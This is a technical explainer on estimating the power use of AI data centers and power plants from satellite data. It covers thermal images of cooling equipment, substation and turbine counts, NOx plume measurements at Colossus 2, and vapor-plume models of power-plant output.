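In very cold places, ice cover on cooling lakes may be an easier sign of how much heat a facility gives off. *Thermodynamics of partially frozen cooling lakes* (2010) found that ice cover on a power plant's lake in Midland, Michigan, varied almost linearly with the rate at which the plant added heat. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) collected the images from aircraft.

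### The heat-island dispute

A public dispute in 2026 gives some idea of how little a data center's waste heat raises the surface temperatures that satellites measure. It began with a preprint by nine researchers from the University of Cambridge, Nanyang Technological University and elsewhere. The preprint used 20 years of satellite data and had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Dezeen's *Study links data centres to heat island effects worldwide*. Fortune (2026) reported that it found average warming of about 2°C at more than 6,000 data centers, up to 9°C in some cases, and effects as far as 10 kilometers away.

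Waste heat is unlikely to explain warming on that scale. The land within 10 kilometers of a site covers 314 square kilometers. If all of it warmed by 1°C, it would radiate an extra 1.7 gigawatts and also lose more heat to the air. Colossus 2, one of the world's largest sites, had a facility capacity of somewhat over 1 gigawatt in June 2026, and most of the 6,000 data centers must be far smaller. Their exhaust also rises and blows away, so only part of the heat warms the ground.

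Uptime Institute (2026), a data-center research and certification company, made a similar objection based on timing. It accepts that residents may notice waste heat near a data center, but says the heat from the sites in the study could not explain the abrupt temperature increases. Data centers reach full power gradually, whereas construction replaces grass or trees with roofs and asphalt within months, so the new surfaces are more likely to cause an abrupt rise.

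Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation studied twelve facilities near Tokyo and reportedly found a temperature drop at the main site. HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate* gives these results:

- Landsat surface temperatures at the main site fell by about 1.8 to 2.2°C after development, relative to several comparison areas.
- There was no statistically significant warming at the main building in the deepest hours of the night.
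- The larger cluster warmed by about 0.20°C, mainly because developed surfaces released heat they had absorbed during the day.
- Widespread regional warming would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

HeadTopics' article is openly partisan and attacks opponents of data centers, so its account of the study should be read with some caution. The results are at least physically plausible, because a pale roof that reflects sunlight could cool a site by 2°C. If the emissivity map still described the ground that was there before the building, a shiny metal roof could also look cooler than it is, and part of the measured cooling would be an error.

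The studies report changes in opposite directions, but both changes are around 2°C at the sites themselves. The 0.20°C at the Tokyo cluster is the strongest candidate for a waste-heat signal, but it is only a tenth as large, and Jing reportedly attributes most of it to something else. Anyone estimating power from Landsat temperatures would need to detect a few tenths of a degree at sites where a new roof can change the reading by 2°C. The hot exhaust near Phoenix doesn't contradict this, because researchers there measured air temperatures close to the equipment and in the neighborhoods downwind.

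### Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers

A sharper image can distinguish the cooling equipment from the roof. For a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller, the analyst can then use the heat balance from the fan-counting method, but estimate the temperature rise from the image instead of assuming it.

Satellite thermal cameras barely detect the warm exhaust air. To image the ground, they use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent. They instead record the fan blades, guards and coils that the exhaust passes over. These should be close to the temperature of the exhaust, but sky reflections and gaps between the units make the reading less accurate.

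An error of 2°C in a temperature rise of 10°C changes the heat estimate by 20%. Air flow is a bigger problem because a single thermal image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning, and fans at half speed remove about half the heat at the same temperature rise.

Automatic controls make this worse, because they adjust the fans to keep the cooling liquid at a set temperature. Suppose the outside air is at 20°C and a dry cooler has to supply liquid at 30°C. At full load the liquid returns from the servers at 40°C, so it averages 35°C in the coils, or 15°C above the air. If the servers' power falls by half and the pumps keep the same flow, the liquid returns at 35°C and averages 32.5°C, or 12.5°C above the air. Because the fans slow down, the visible temperature difference falls by only 17% when the heat falls by 50%.

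This method is simpler than counting fans in one way. If the goal is to estimate facility power, the heat from a chiller's compressor doesn't have to be subtracted, because facility power already includes the electricity the compressor uses.

No published study seems to have compared thermal images of dry coolers with metered heat. The best evidence comes from cooling towers, which are harder to measure.

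### Cooling towers

A cooling tower can remove more heat without getting much warmer. *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, explains that a tower always transfers the full heat load to the atmosphere. The temperature at which it does so depends on the tower's capability and the *wet-bulb temperature*, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water in the surrounding air. So an oversized tower on a dry night can handle a large load while its water stays quite cool.

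Most of the heat from a wet cooling tower leaves in water vapor, so the analyst also needs the humidity of the exhaust. *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the exhaust is saturated with water, so that its humidity can be calculated from its temperature. If the outside air is at 20°C with 60% relative humidity and the exhaust leaves at 30°C, each cubic meter of exhaust carries about 61 kilojoules out of the tower, 50 of them in vapor. That figure is 19% higher if the exhaust is actually at 32°C, or 13% higher if the outside humidity is actually 40%. Fan speed affects the estimate as much as it does for a dry cooler.

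Savannah River and RIT developed a method for this problem because US intelligence analysts wanted to estimate activity at suspected weapons sites. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes the resulting program. The program starts with a guessed temperature for the water entering the cooling tower and calculates how warm the tower would look in that night's weather. It adjusts the guess until the calculated temperature matches the one in the image, then uses the final value to calculate the heat. The analyst still has to know or estimate the water flow.

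The best place to measure is the *throat*, the round opening that holds the fan. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009) calculates how the plume and the shape of the tower distort its apparent temperature. Savannah River's program corrects for this with a formula fitted to 32,400 simulated combinations of conditions. With the manual's sample values for a camera about 100 meters above the ground, when the fan blades are in view, the throat looks 1.8°C colder than it is. If the blades' emissivity were 0.8 instead of the sample value of 0.9, the reading would be another 1.1°C too cold. In the exhaust example above, an uncorrected error of that size would put the heat estimate off by roughly a quarter.

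A satellite camera's pixels are also usually too large to separate the throat from the deck around it. A HotSat pixel is more than half as wide as one of the 5.5-meter fans at Google's Omaha site. Savannah River's program can use an average over the whole top of the tower, but if the satellite is more than about 45° from overhead, the rim around the fan hides the throat completely. Aleman and Garrett expect much larger uncertainty when only the rim and a solid deck are visible.

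Tests on cooling towers at the Savannah River Site compared the model's predictions of how much the water cooled with measurements. If the water flow is known, a percentage error in the predicted cooling produces the same percentage error in the estimated heat.

| Tower cell | Fan | Average cooling of the water | Typical error | Error as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area, cell 1 | On | 3.18°C | 0.75°C | 24% |
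| F-Area, cell 1 | Off | 0.81°C | 0.72°C | 89% |
| H-Area, cell 2 | On | 3.55°C | 0.91°C | 26% |
| H-Area, cell 2 | Off | 1.31°C | 0.85°C | 65% |

Typical error here means root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The averages were much closer. In the first row, the model predicted an average of 3.17°C. The new version was not better everywhere, since the previous one had a typical error of only 0.56°C for the H-Area cell with the fan on.

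These errors are for the tower model alone, which Aleman and Garrett ran with readings from instruments at the site. A satellite estimate would add errors from the image, the weather data and the guess at the water flow, so an error of 25% with the fans on is closer to a best case.

The H-Area measurements also show that a tower can give off warmer air while cooling its water less. With the fan off, the exhaust was on average 7.3°C warmer than the outside air, and the water cooled by 1.3°C. With the fan on, the exhaust was 1.2°C cooler than the outside air, and the water cooled by almost three times as much. The two sets of readings come from partly different months, so weather may explain some of the difference, but an analyst who assumed the warmer tower was the busier one would probably have been wrong.

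Another approach is to photograph the visible plume. Sobecki and colleagues did this at a gas-fired power plant whose twelve-cell cooling tower released 400 to 700 MW of heat. Eight cameras on the ground measured the plume's volume 289 times, and a model calculated how much heat would produce a plume of that size. The average error was 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data.

Individual estimates were far less accurate than the average. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) reports errors from nearly zero to 118% for the same 289 cases. The model explained only 36% of the variation in the tower's output. A constant guess of 550 MW would never have been off by more than 38%, because the tower always stayed between 400 and 700 MW. The good average is therefore weak evidence that the method can tell a high-output day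 from a low-output one.

A neural network raised the explained variation to over 95%, but its inputs included operating data from the plant, and an outside observer wouldn't have such data for a data center. There might also be no plume to measure, since dry air evaporates the droplets quickly.

### What thermal images of data centers have shown

In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, Friedland and Holloway used Landsat 8 images to show that the QTS Atlanta 1 data center was visibly warmer than its surroundings in the first half of 2022. They didn't estimate its power use, and a large warehouse in the sun might also look warmer than its surroundings. Comparing the data center with similar roofs nearby, preferably at night, would be a better test of whether its servers caused the warmth.

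The best-known image so far shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) published it in December 2025, with 3.5-meter pixels. According to the company, warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards indicate which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu didn't name the site. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, places the Riot Platforms mine in Rockdale and lists its power use as 700 MW.

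SatVu described the picture as showing near-real-time activity, but HotSat-1 had failed two years before the picture's release. According to Space.com, the satellite most likely took the image in 2023. The image demonstrates well what the camera can see, but it is limited evidence about power because SatVu published neither an estimate in megawatts nor operating records that would let others check which halls were running.

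SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents HotSat-2's first published images, which show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia but no data centers. The satellite imaged Cuba's Hermanos Díaz refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. That is encouraging for detecting early that a site has started up, but refineries are easier targets than a row of coils a few degrees warmer than the air because they contain furnaces and other very hot equipment.

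Thermal images can most easily help determine whether a data center has started operating. SatVu's Thomas Cobti told Payload that the images can show when a site's air conditioning is turned on and when its substations begin to emit heat. A warm row of chillers on a cold night is strong evidence that something is running, though the owner may only be testing the equipment before the servers arrive. A row that looks cold is weaker evidence that nothing is running, especially if the site uses cooling towers.

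A single sharp image may also be enough to show which halls are active. The halls share the same weather and roughly the same air between them and the satellite, so many of the errors in absolute temperature cancel out when an analyst compares them. Identifying the inactive halls can then lower the upper limit on the site's power draw. If a campus has ten identical halls of 50 MW and the cooling for four of them is clearly off, the other six can't be drawing more than 300 MW. They could be drawing much less, because a lightly loaded hall may look almost as warm as a full one. If several halls share cooling equipment, even the upper limit is uncertain.

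No published study appears to have tested a megawatt estimate from thermal satellite images against a data center's electricity meter. A useful test would need images of the same site at several known loads and in different weather, and the analysts would have to choose their method before seeing the meter readings. The Savannah River results are the closest substitute, and they suggest errors of at least 25% for a single image of a cooling tower with its fans on.

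## What do substations and on-site generators add?

The estimates so far all start from the heat that leaves a data center. Power equipment allows a separate estimate, because a site can't use more electricity than its grid connection and its own generators can deliver. But counting transformers or turbines, like counting chillers, gives only capacity, and the site may use far less.

### How a substation limits a site's power

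From above, a typical US substation looks like a gray concrete lot with steel frames, thin metal bars and several large boxes, which are the transformers. A similar lot without the boxes is probably a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The voltage of the incoming line gives a first idea of scale. For a standard three-phase line:

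**Apparent power = √3 × voltage × current**

Delivering one gigawatt takes a current of about 1,150 amperes at 500 kilovolts, but about 5,800 amperes at 100 kilovolts. The higher current would require several lines or much heavier wires, so utilities tend to use very high voltages for very large loads. High-voltage lines have taller towers and longer insulators. US intelligence analysts studied power lines to estimate the output of Soviet nuclear sites.

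A high voltage doesn't prove that a site uses much power, however, because a 500-kilovolt line could carry 100 MW or 1 GW. In November 2026, Elon Musk said that a 500-kilovolt connection would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more power. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, had given no figure, and its last documented approval was for somewhat over 100 MW.

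The transformers narrow the range. Manufacturers rate them in *megavolt-amperes* (MVA), a unit of apparent power. Some of the current in an alternating-current circuit only moves energy back and forth, so the useful power is a little lower:

**Power in MW = apparent power in MVA × power factor**

At an assumed power factor of 0.95, a 100 MVA transformer can deliver 95 MW. Redundancy reduces usable capacity much more. Three 60 MVA transformers can together deliver 171 MW, but an owner who wants to keep running after one fails can plan for only 114 MW. Four of the same transformers, installed as two complete sets, can deliver 228 MW, but the site can still use only 114 MW if one set has to be able to carry the full load. The image shows the transformers but not which redundancy rule the owner follows.

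Satellite imagery doesn't show transformers' ratings. Larger transformers generally have bigger tanks and more radiators, but Epoch AI hasn't published a formula for transformers like the one it uses for cooling units. An analyst usually has to compare the substation with one of known capacity.

Some substations can't be compared this way because they are indoors. In China, a rectangular building often covers the whole substation, and Epoch AI recognizes it by the cables that come out. The Federation of American Scientists has seen indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is one reason to enclose them. Other reasons are noise and the use of gas-insulated switchgear, which separates live parts with gas instead of open air. The United States also has enclosed substations, including a 500-kilovolt one at a TVA power plant that the American Public Power Association describes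 as the country's largest of its kind. An image from before the roof went on might show the transformers. After that, the size of the building is a poor guide, since gas-insulated equipment needs much less room.

An analyst also has to check that a substation serves the data center, because one next to the site may instead supply a nearby steel mill.

### The three substations at Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists used substation size to estimate power capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis. In July 2024, the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image that labeled the existing substation northeast of the building as 8 MW and a future one to the northwest as 150 MW. An October 2025 image shows a third substation to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW.

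MLGW (2025) had published its own figures that May, and they broadly agree:

| Substation | Capacity from labels or image | Supply according to MLGW |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast (existing) | 8 MW | 8 MW |
| Northwest (new) | 150 MW | 142 MW |
| Southeast (under construction in May 2025) | About 150 MW, from its size | A further 150 MW, if TVA approved |

TVA had approved 150 MW for the whole site, and 8 MW of that came through the old substation, which left 142 MW for the new one. The Federation takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that exact estimates may not be feasible, but this split is a simpler explanation. The new substation may well be able to deliver the full 150 MW.

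The old substation is a better example of capacity exceeding supply. Before the supercomputer started up, WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that MLGW would raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW for $760,000. DataCenter Dynamics described the same upgrade. If MLGW went ahead with it, the substation was supplying less than a sixth of its capacity in May 2025.

The match at the third substation is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. MLGW had publicly announced the additional 150 MW five months before the satellite image was taken. The analysts could also compare the site with an ideal reference, a neighboring substation built for the same customer, connected to the same utility and sized for the same request. They would rarely have such a reference in a country that doesn't publish capacities.

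Images were more useful for the timing. In Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Colossus 1*, the third substation looks complete on September 17, 2025, but has no visible connection to the building. Construction was still under way in its yard a month later. On February 11, 2026, red cables ran from the substation to the building. TVA's board authorized up to 150 MW of additional firm power for xAI that month, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*.

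An analyst who counted the substation as soon as it looked finished would therefore have added 150 MW about five months too early. Epoch AI may also have been early. Its timeline raises the site's IT power from 268 to 340 MW in November 2025, with a note that the third substation was expected to power the building that fall. On-site generators could have supplied the extra power in the meantime.

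The substations also don't set an upper limit on the site's power. They supply 300 MW in total, but 340 MW of IT power would require at least 408 MW of facility power at Epoch AI's lower default peak PUE of 1.2. Either the IT estimate is too high, the servers run below full power, or xAI generates some of the electricity itself. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* describes 150 MW of batteries at the site and a plan to keep some gas turbines as backup. Batteries can cover a shortfall only temporarily because they have to recharge.

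MLGW's agreement with xAI also requires the company to reduce its grid use when demand is high. At those times, even a perfect measurement of substation power could fall while the servers kept running on batteries or turbines.

### Reading the load from a transformer's heat

A transformer turns a small part of the power passing through it into heat, so its temperature carries some information about its load:

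**Losses = core losses + full-load winding losses × (load / rated load)²**

Core losses come from magnetizing the iron core and continue as long as the transformer is switched on. Winding losses come from the resistance of the coils and quadruple when the current doubles. In a typical large transformer, oil carries the heat from both to the tank walls and radiators, where a thermal camera could detect it.

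Suppose, for illustration, that at full load core losses make up 20% of total losses and the tank is 40°C warmer than the air, and that the temperature rise is proportional to the losses.

| Load | Tank temperature above the air |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8°C |
| 25% | 10°C |
| 50% | 16°C |
| 75% | 26°C |
| 100% | 40°C |

If the camera reads 26°C with an error of up to 3°C, the load is between 68% and 81%. If it reads 10°C with the same error, the load could be anything from zero to 40%. The method therefore works much better for heavily loaded transformers, but many data-center transformers are not heavily loaded because of redundancy. When two transformers that can each carry the whole site share the load, each runs at half its capacity or less.

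A transformer is in some ways a better target than a chiller. Its painted tank emits thermal radiation well, and its oil warms slowly, so one image reflects the load over the past few hours. But many transformers have fans that switch on as the oil gets hotter, which would make the values in the right-hand column of the table vary less. Sun and wind also change the tank's temperature. The analyst would need the manufacturer's loss and temperature figures for that model, and the result would be in MVA, because the heat depends on current. Even at HotSat-2's 3.5-meter resolution, each tank would probably cover only a few pixels.

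Nobody seems to have published a test of this from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists mentions heat from substations only as a subject for future research. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 185 publications on extracting energy information from aerial and satellite data. Fourteen used thermal imagery, and the review lists their applications as estimating solar potential and finding defects in solar panels. It covers work up to March 2020, before either HotSat satellite was in orbit.

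SatVu's more modest claim, that thermal images can show when a substation begins to emit heat, is easier to believe. But in the example above, an energized transformer with no load is still 8°C warmer than the air. A warm substation is good evidence of a live grid connection, but a site may have one months before its servers arrive.

### Counting turbines and diesel generators

Many AI data centers now generate some or all of their own electricity, usually with gas turbines. In satellite images, the turbines appear in rows, all facing the same way, with round exhaust stacks and square air filters. Backup diesel generators are smaller, plainer boxes along the walls of the data halls. They can look like chillers, but they have no visible fans on top.

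Counting turbines has already revealed a discrepancy with permits. Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 turbines in April 2025, but the available permits covered only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI was by then allowed to have.

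Converting a turbine count to megawatts requires knowing the capacity of each turbine. Colossus 2's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, had at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of 495 MW in February 2026, or about 18 MW each, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. State records for August list 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,771 MW, or about 26 MW each. An analyst who multiplied the new count by the old average would have estimated 1,265 MW.

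The state's records also list each turbine's expected output at the site separately from its nameplate capacity. Gas turbines produce less power on hot days because warm air is thinner, and some units may be spares.

If their sizes are identified correctly, on-site turbines can provide a useful check on the cooling estimate. For June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Colossus 2's power generation could support about 900 MW of IT power, 6% more than the 850 MW estimated from its cooling equipment. The two estimates rely on different equipment, but both describe capacity rather than actual electricity use.

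The turbines may also be some distance from the data center. SemiAnalysis noted that its August 2025 image of Colossus 2 showed no on-site substation. In July 2025, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address and no power to the supercomputer. The Southaven plant is about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line, so an analyst who looked only inside the data center's fence would have missed its main power source.

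Diesel generators provide a rougher check. In the United States, they normally need an air-quality permit, which lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Owners often install enough to run the whole site through a blackout, so the generators' total capacity can be close to the site's peak power. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. An owner might decide that restarting an interrupted training run costs less than buying hundreds of diesel engines. A low generator count is therefore poor evidence that a large site uses little power.

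### Measuring Colossus 2's exhaust

A running turbine releases exhaust, so emissions can provide evidence of power draw that a turbine count can't. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) measured pollution from the Southaven plant with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour from geostationary orbit. Its pixels are 2 by 4.5 kilometers, far too coarse to show a turbine, but it can measure the nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in the air above each pixel. Burning fuel at high temperatures produces NO₂ and nitric oxide (NO), together called NOx.

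The researchers first compared April to July 2025, before the plant started, with the same months of 2026. Average NO₂ within 10 kilometers rose by 50%, and the peak moved from the Memphis urban area to the pixel just north of the plant. Average wind speed fell by only about 15%, too little to explain the change. An older TVA gas plant nearby couldn't explain it either, because its stack monitors recorded only about 20 kilograms of NOx an hour in both periods.

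They then estimated emissions for each two-week period from August 2025 to August 2026:

1. Select the hours with little cloud and a wind of at least 3 meters per second.
2. Rotate each image so that the wind always blows in the same direction, then average the images. A plume too faint to see in one image can then stand out.
3. Subtract Memphis's ordinary pollution, using images from December 2024 to June 2025.
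4. Add up the NO₂ along lines across the plume at different distances from the plant.
5. Convert each total into an emission rate.

The conversion uses the *cross-sectional flux* method:

**NOx emission rate = NO₂ across the plume × wind speed × ratio of NOx to NO₂**

The NO₂ total is in kilograms per meter of plume, and multiplying by the wind speed gives kilograms per second. The researchers used a NOx-to-NO₂ ratio of 1.38. Close to the plant, much of the NO has not yet turned into NO₂, and far downwind, chemical reactions have removed some of the NOx. Both effects make the estimate too low, so the researchers averaged only the highest 20% of the estimates along the plume. Using the highest 30% or 10% instead changed the result by less than 1%.

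Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks. It underestimated emissions by an average factor of 1.78, with a range of 1.44 to 1.89 across plants. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the monitor readings, so they multiplied the Southaven estimates by 1.78 to correct for this underestimation. Other studies have also found that TEMPO estimates of power plant emissions were too low.

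| Period | Estimated NOx emissions |
|---|---|
| December 2025, first detection | 530 ± 220 kg per hour |
| Average after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 kg per hour |
| August 2026, highest | About 1,250 ± 235 kg per hour |

The errors are one standard deviation. For the average after February, the error of ±165 kilograms an hour combines 68 from the calibration with 150 from the spread among 11 two-week estimates. Some of that spread is probably real change in the plant's output, so the average may be more accurate than ±165 suggests. But the seven calibration plants have no significant urban pollution nearby, and the researchers subtracted the background differently there, so the calibration doesn't measure the error that Memphis's traffic and other industry add.

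The average is about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour expected under the permit for 41 permanent turbines, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26. Those turbines are to have *selective catalytic reduction* (SCR), which removes most of the NOx from the exhaust. Only 14 of the 69 turbines at the site had it in late July 2026. Even a large calibration error would leave emissions far above the permit figure, so the study is strong evidence about pollution, but its evidence about electricity is more limited.

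### From nitrogen oxides to megawatt-hours

Converting the emissions into electricity takes one more number:

**Electricity generated = NOx emitted / NOx per kilowatt-hour**

Gauld and colleagues give a figure of 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without SCR, but it can't be used to estimate generation from emissions. They calculated it by dividing 870 kilograms an hour by 933.5 MW, the average installed capacity of those turbines, so dividing 870 by 0.93 would just return the installed capacity. If the turbines ran at 60% of capacity, they generated 560 MW and emitted about 1.55 grams per kilowatt-hour. Gauld and colleagues infer that only part of the fleet was running at times, because emissions rose later than capacity did.

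An independent figure for NOx per kilowatt-hour would have to come from stack measurements of each turbine model at known loads, since the rate changes with load. The analyst would also need to know which turbines were running, and especially which of those had SCR. According to the permit figures, the permanent plant would emit 47 kilograms an hour from 1.2 GW of capacity, or about 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour at full power. About 50 MW of turbines emitting 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour would produce the same hourly total. If xAI replaced half its turbines with SCR units, emissions could fall by almost half with no change in the electricity generated.

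TEMPO relies on sunlight, so it can't measure emissions at night, and the researchers also discarded cloudy and calm periods. A data center that runs steadily may emit at a similar rate around the clock, but its turbines could generate more power on hot afternoons, when cooling uses more electricity.

At 870 kilograms an hour, the plant would emit about 626 tonnes in 30 days. If stack tests gave an average of 1.2 grams per kilowatt-hour, those emissions would correspond to 522,000 megawatt-hours of generation, an average of 725 MW. A 25% error in the emission factor, combined with the 19% error in the emissions, would make the result uncertain by about 31%. The estimate would still be useful, because neither chillers nor turbine counts can show average draw over a month.

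The result would be the power plant's output, which may differ from Colossus 2's electricity use. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, xAI's other off-grid data center used the same plant. The analyst would have to divide the output between the two data centers, then add any power from the grid.

Grid power became important in late 2026. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that TVA has confirmed the connection but not how many megawatts it supplies. SpaceX has reportedly agreed to remove the 69 turbines over a year as it prepares to run a permanent 1.2 GW plant. Gauld and colleagues calculate that even if that plant ran at full power, TEMPO could not detect emissions at the permitted level.

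## How well have satellites estimated the output of power stations?

Power stations are a much better test of satellite methods than data centers, whose owners rarely publish meter readings. Coal plants and many gas plants drive a turbine with steam, then cool the steam back to water. A coal plant that turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 2,600 MW of fuel to generate 1,000 MW. If 12% of the fuel energy leaves through the stack and in other losses, the cooling system has to remove the remaining 1,300 MW using cooling towers, dry coolers or river water. This heat rises and falls with the plant's output. Many plants in the United States, Europe and Australia report their output at least hourly, so researchers can compare a satellite image with what the plant was generating at the time.

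The largest effort of this kind belongs to Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks greenhouse gas emissions and counts Al Gore among its founders. Two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero, developed the method in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024). They wanted to know how much carbon dioxide each plant emits, but they estimate its electricity first:

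**Electricity generated = capacity × capacity factor × hours**

**CO₂ emitted = electricity generated × CO₂ per megawatt-hour**

The *capacity factor* is a plant's actual output divided by what it would produce at full power, so it corresponds to a data center's load factor. Researchers take the capacity from an inventory of power plants and only have to estimate the capacity factor from satellite images. For data centers, too, electricity use is harder to estimate than capacity.

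### When a vapor plume is visible

Water vapor is invisible. The white plume above a cooling tower is made of tiny droplets, which form when warm, damp exhaust mixes with colder air. The amount of vapor that air can hold rises steeply with temperature, so the mixture can contain more vapor than it can hold, and the surplus condenses.

Suppose a tower's exhaust is saturated at 30°C, with about 27 grams of vapor per kilogram of air, and mixes with an equal amount of outside air:

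| | Cold, damp day | Hot, dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | 5°C, 70% relative humidity | 35°C, 20% relative humidity |
| Temperature of the mixture | 17.5°C | 32.5°C |
| Vapor in the mixture | 16 g/kg | 17 g/kg |
| Most vapor it can hold | 13 g/kg | 32 g/kg |
| Result | Up to 3 g/kg condenses | No droplets |

On the hot day, each kilogram of exhaust still carries away a little over half as much heat as on the cold day, but the exhaust is invisible.

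The method relies on the fact that, in the same weather, a busier cooling tower usually has a larger plume, because its exhaust is warmer and wetter or there is more of it. Wind also stretches the plume. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* leaves wind out because it made no significant difference to the results, perhaps because the researchers lacked precise wind data for each plant.

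The researchers also use plumes from *scrubbers*, which remove sulfur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust and leave it saturated with water. Scrubber plumes are smaller and fade sooner, so the researchers discard images taken in any of these conditions:

- 14°C or warmer, with relative humidity of 26% or less
- 24°C or warmer, with relative humidity of 36% or less
- 32°C or warmer, at any humidity

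They don't apply these limits to *natural-draft towers*, the tall, curved concrete shells in which warm air rises without fans. These towers make the largest plumes. *Mechanical-draft towers*, such as those at Google's Omaha site, use fans and are harder to monitor because their plumes can disperse quickly. Dry coolers add no water to the air, so they have no plume in any weather. If an inventory wrongly lists a dry-cooled plant as having wet towers, the software will probably classify the plant as off.

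### The first attempt, with warm water and plumes

In *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet* (2020), Couture, O'Connor and colleagues trained software for the simpler task of telling from one satellite image whether a coal plant was on or off. They tested it on plants with a capacity above 500 MW, 127 with natural-draft or mechanical-draft towers and 36 with *once-through cooling*, which draws water from a river, a lake or the sea and returns it warmer.

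A once-through plant has no cooling plume, but Landsat 8's thermal camera can detect the warm water it discharges. The researchers marked the water outlets on the images so that one group of models could focus on them.

They scored the models by *mean average precision*, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.5 for one that always predicts "on". This is fairer than counting correct predictions, because the plants were on in 82% of the images, so always predicting "on" would be right 82% of the time.

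| Cooling type | Best score, Sentinel-2 | Best score, Landsat 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-draft or mechanical-draft towers | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Once-through | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The once-through scores are only a little better than 0.5. They are weak evidence that the thermal camera helped, because Sentinel-2 doesn't have one and did just as well. Sentinel-2's sharper pictures may have compensated by showing smoke more clearly. With only 36 plants and 100-meter thermal pixels, the experiment doesn't rule out that a sharper thermal camera would do much better. But it did not show that Landsat's thermal images can be used to determine reliably whether a large power plant is running, even when the warm water comes out at a known place.

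Couture and colleagues also noticed that the models often classified plants with cooling towers as off in hot or dry weather, when the plume was invisible, and struggled with mechanical-draft towers. The researchers trained the 2024 models only on plants that had scrubbers or got at least 70% of their cooling from natural-draft towers. The improvement since 2020 therefore comes partly from leaving out the towers that most resemble a data center's.

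### From plumes to megawatt-hours

The 2024 method combines images from three sources. Landsat 8 has 30-meter pixels in visible light and returns every 16 days. The two Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels and together return every 5 days. PlanetScope, a commercial fleet of about 130 small satellites, has 3-meter pixels and passes daily.

The method works as follows:

1. Mark each plant's cooling towers and scrubber stacks on a map by hand.
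2. Cut out a small patch around each one in every usable image. Some of the models also compare the patch with a typical view of the same plant, so that a white roof doesn't count as a plume.
3. Estimate whether the plant is on, meaning above 5% of its capacity. Separately, estimate its capacity factor at that moment.
4. Combine the results from many images into an average capacity factor for the previous 30 days. This step also considers images from up to 180 days earlier for towers and a year earlier for scrubbers, because a plant's past behavior helps predict its present output.
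5. Convert the average into electricity generated. If a plant has both towers and scrubbers, the tower estimate counts twice as much.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on *training*, in which software learns the relationship between plumes and output from plants whose output is known. The training set covered 139 plants in 12 countries, with about 158,000 observations from 2015 to 2022. Of these plants, 74 had natural-draft towers and 99 had scrubbers, with some having both. Each plant had a capacity of at least 500 MW, at least half of it coal.

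The researchers divided the plants into four groups, keeping nearby plants together, and always tested the models on a group left out of training. Otherwise, a model could learn to recognize a particular plant and give its usual output as the estimate.

| Estimate | Natural-draft towers | Scrubbers | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off, from one image (score) | 0.87–0.96 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.50 |
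| Capacity factor, from one image (typical error) | 0.20–0.27 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.34 |
| Average capacity factor over 30 days (typical error) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Typical error again means root-mean-square error. The ranges cover different satellites and types of software.

The on/off results are good, and much better than in 2020. The capacity factor estimates are less precise: for a 1,000 MW plant, an error of 0.20 is 200 MW. The average natural-draft plant ran at 44% of its capacity, so the 30-day error of 0.15 is about a third of a typical plant's output.

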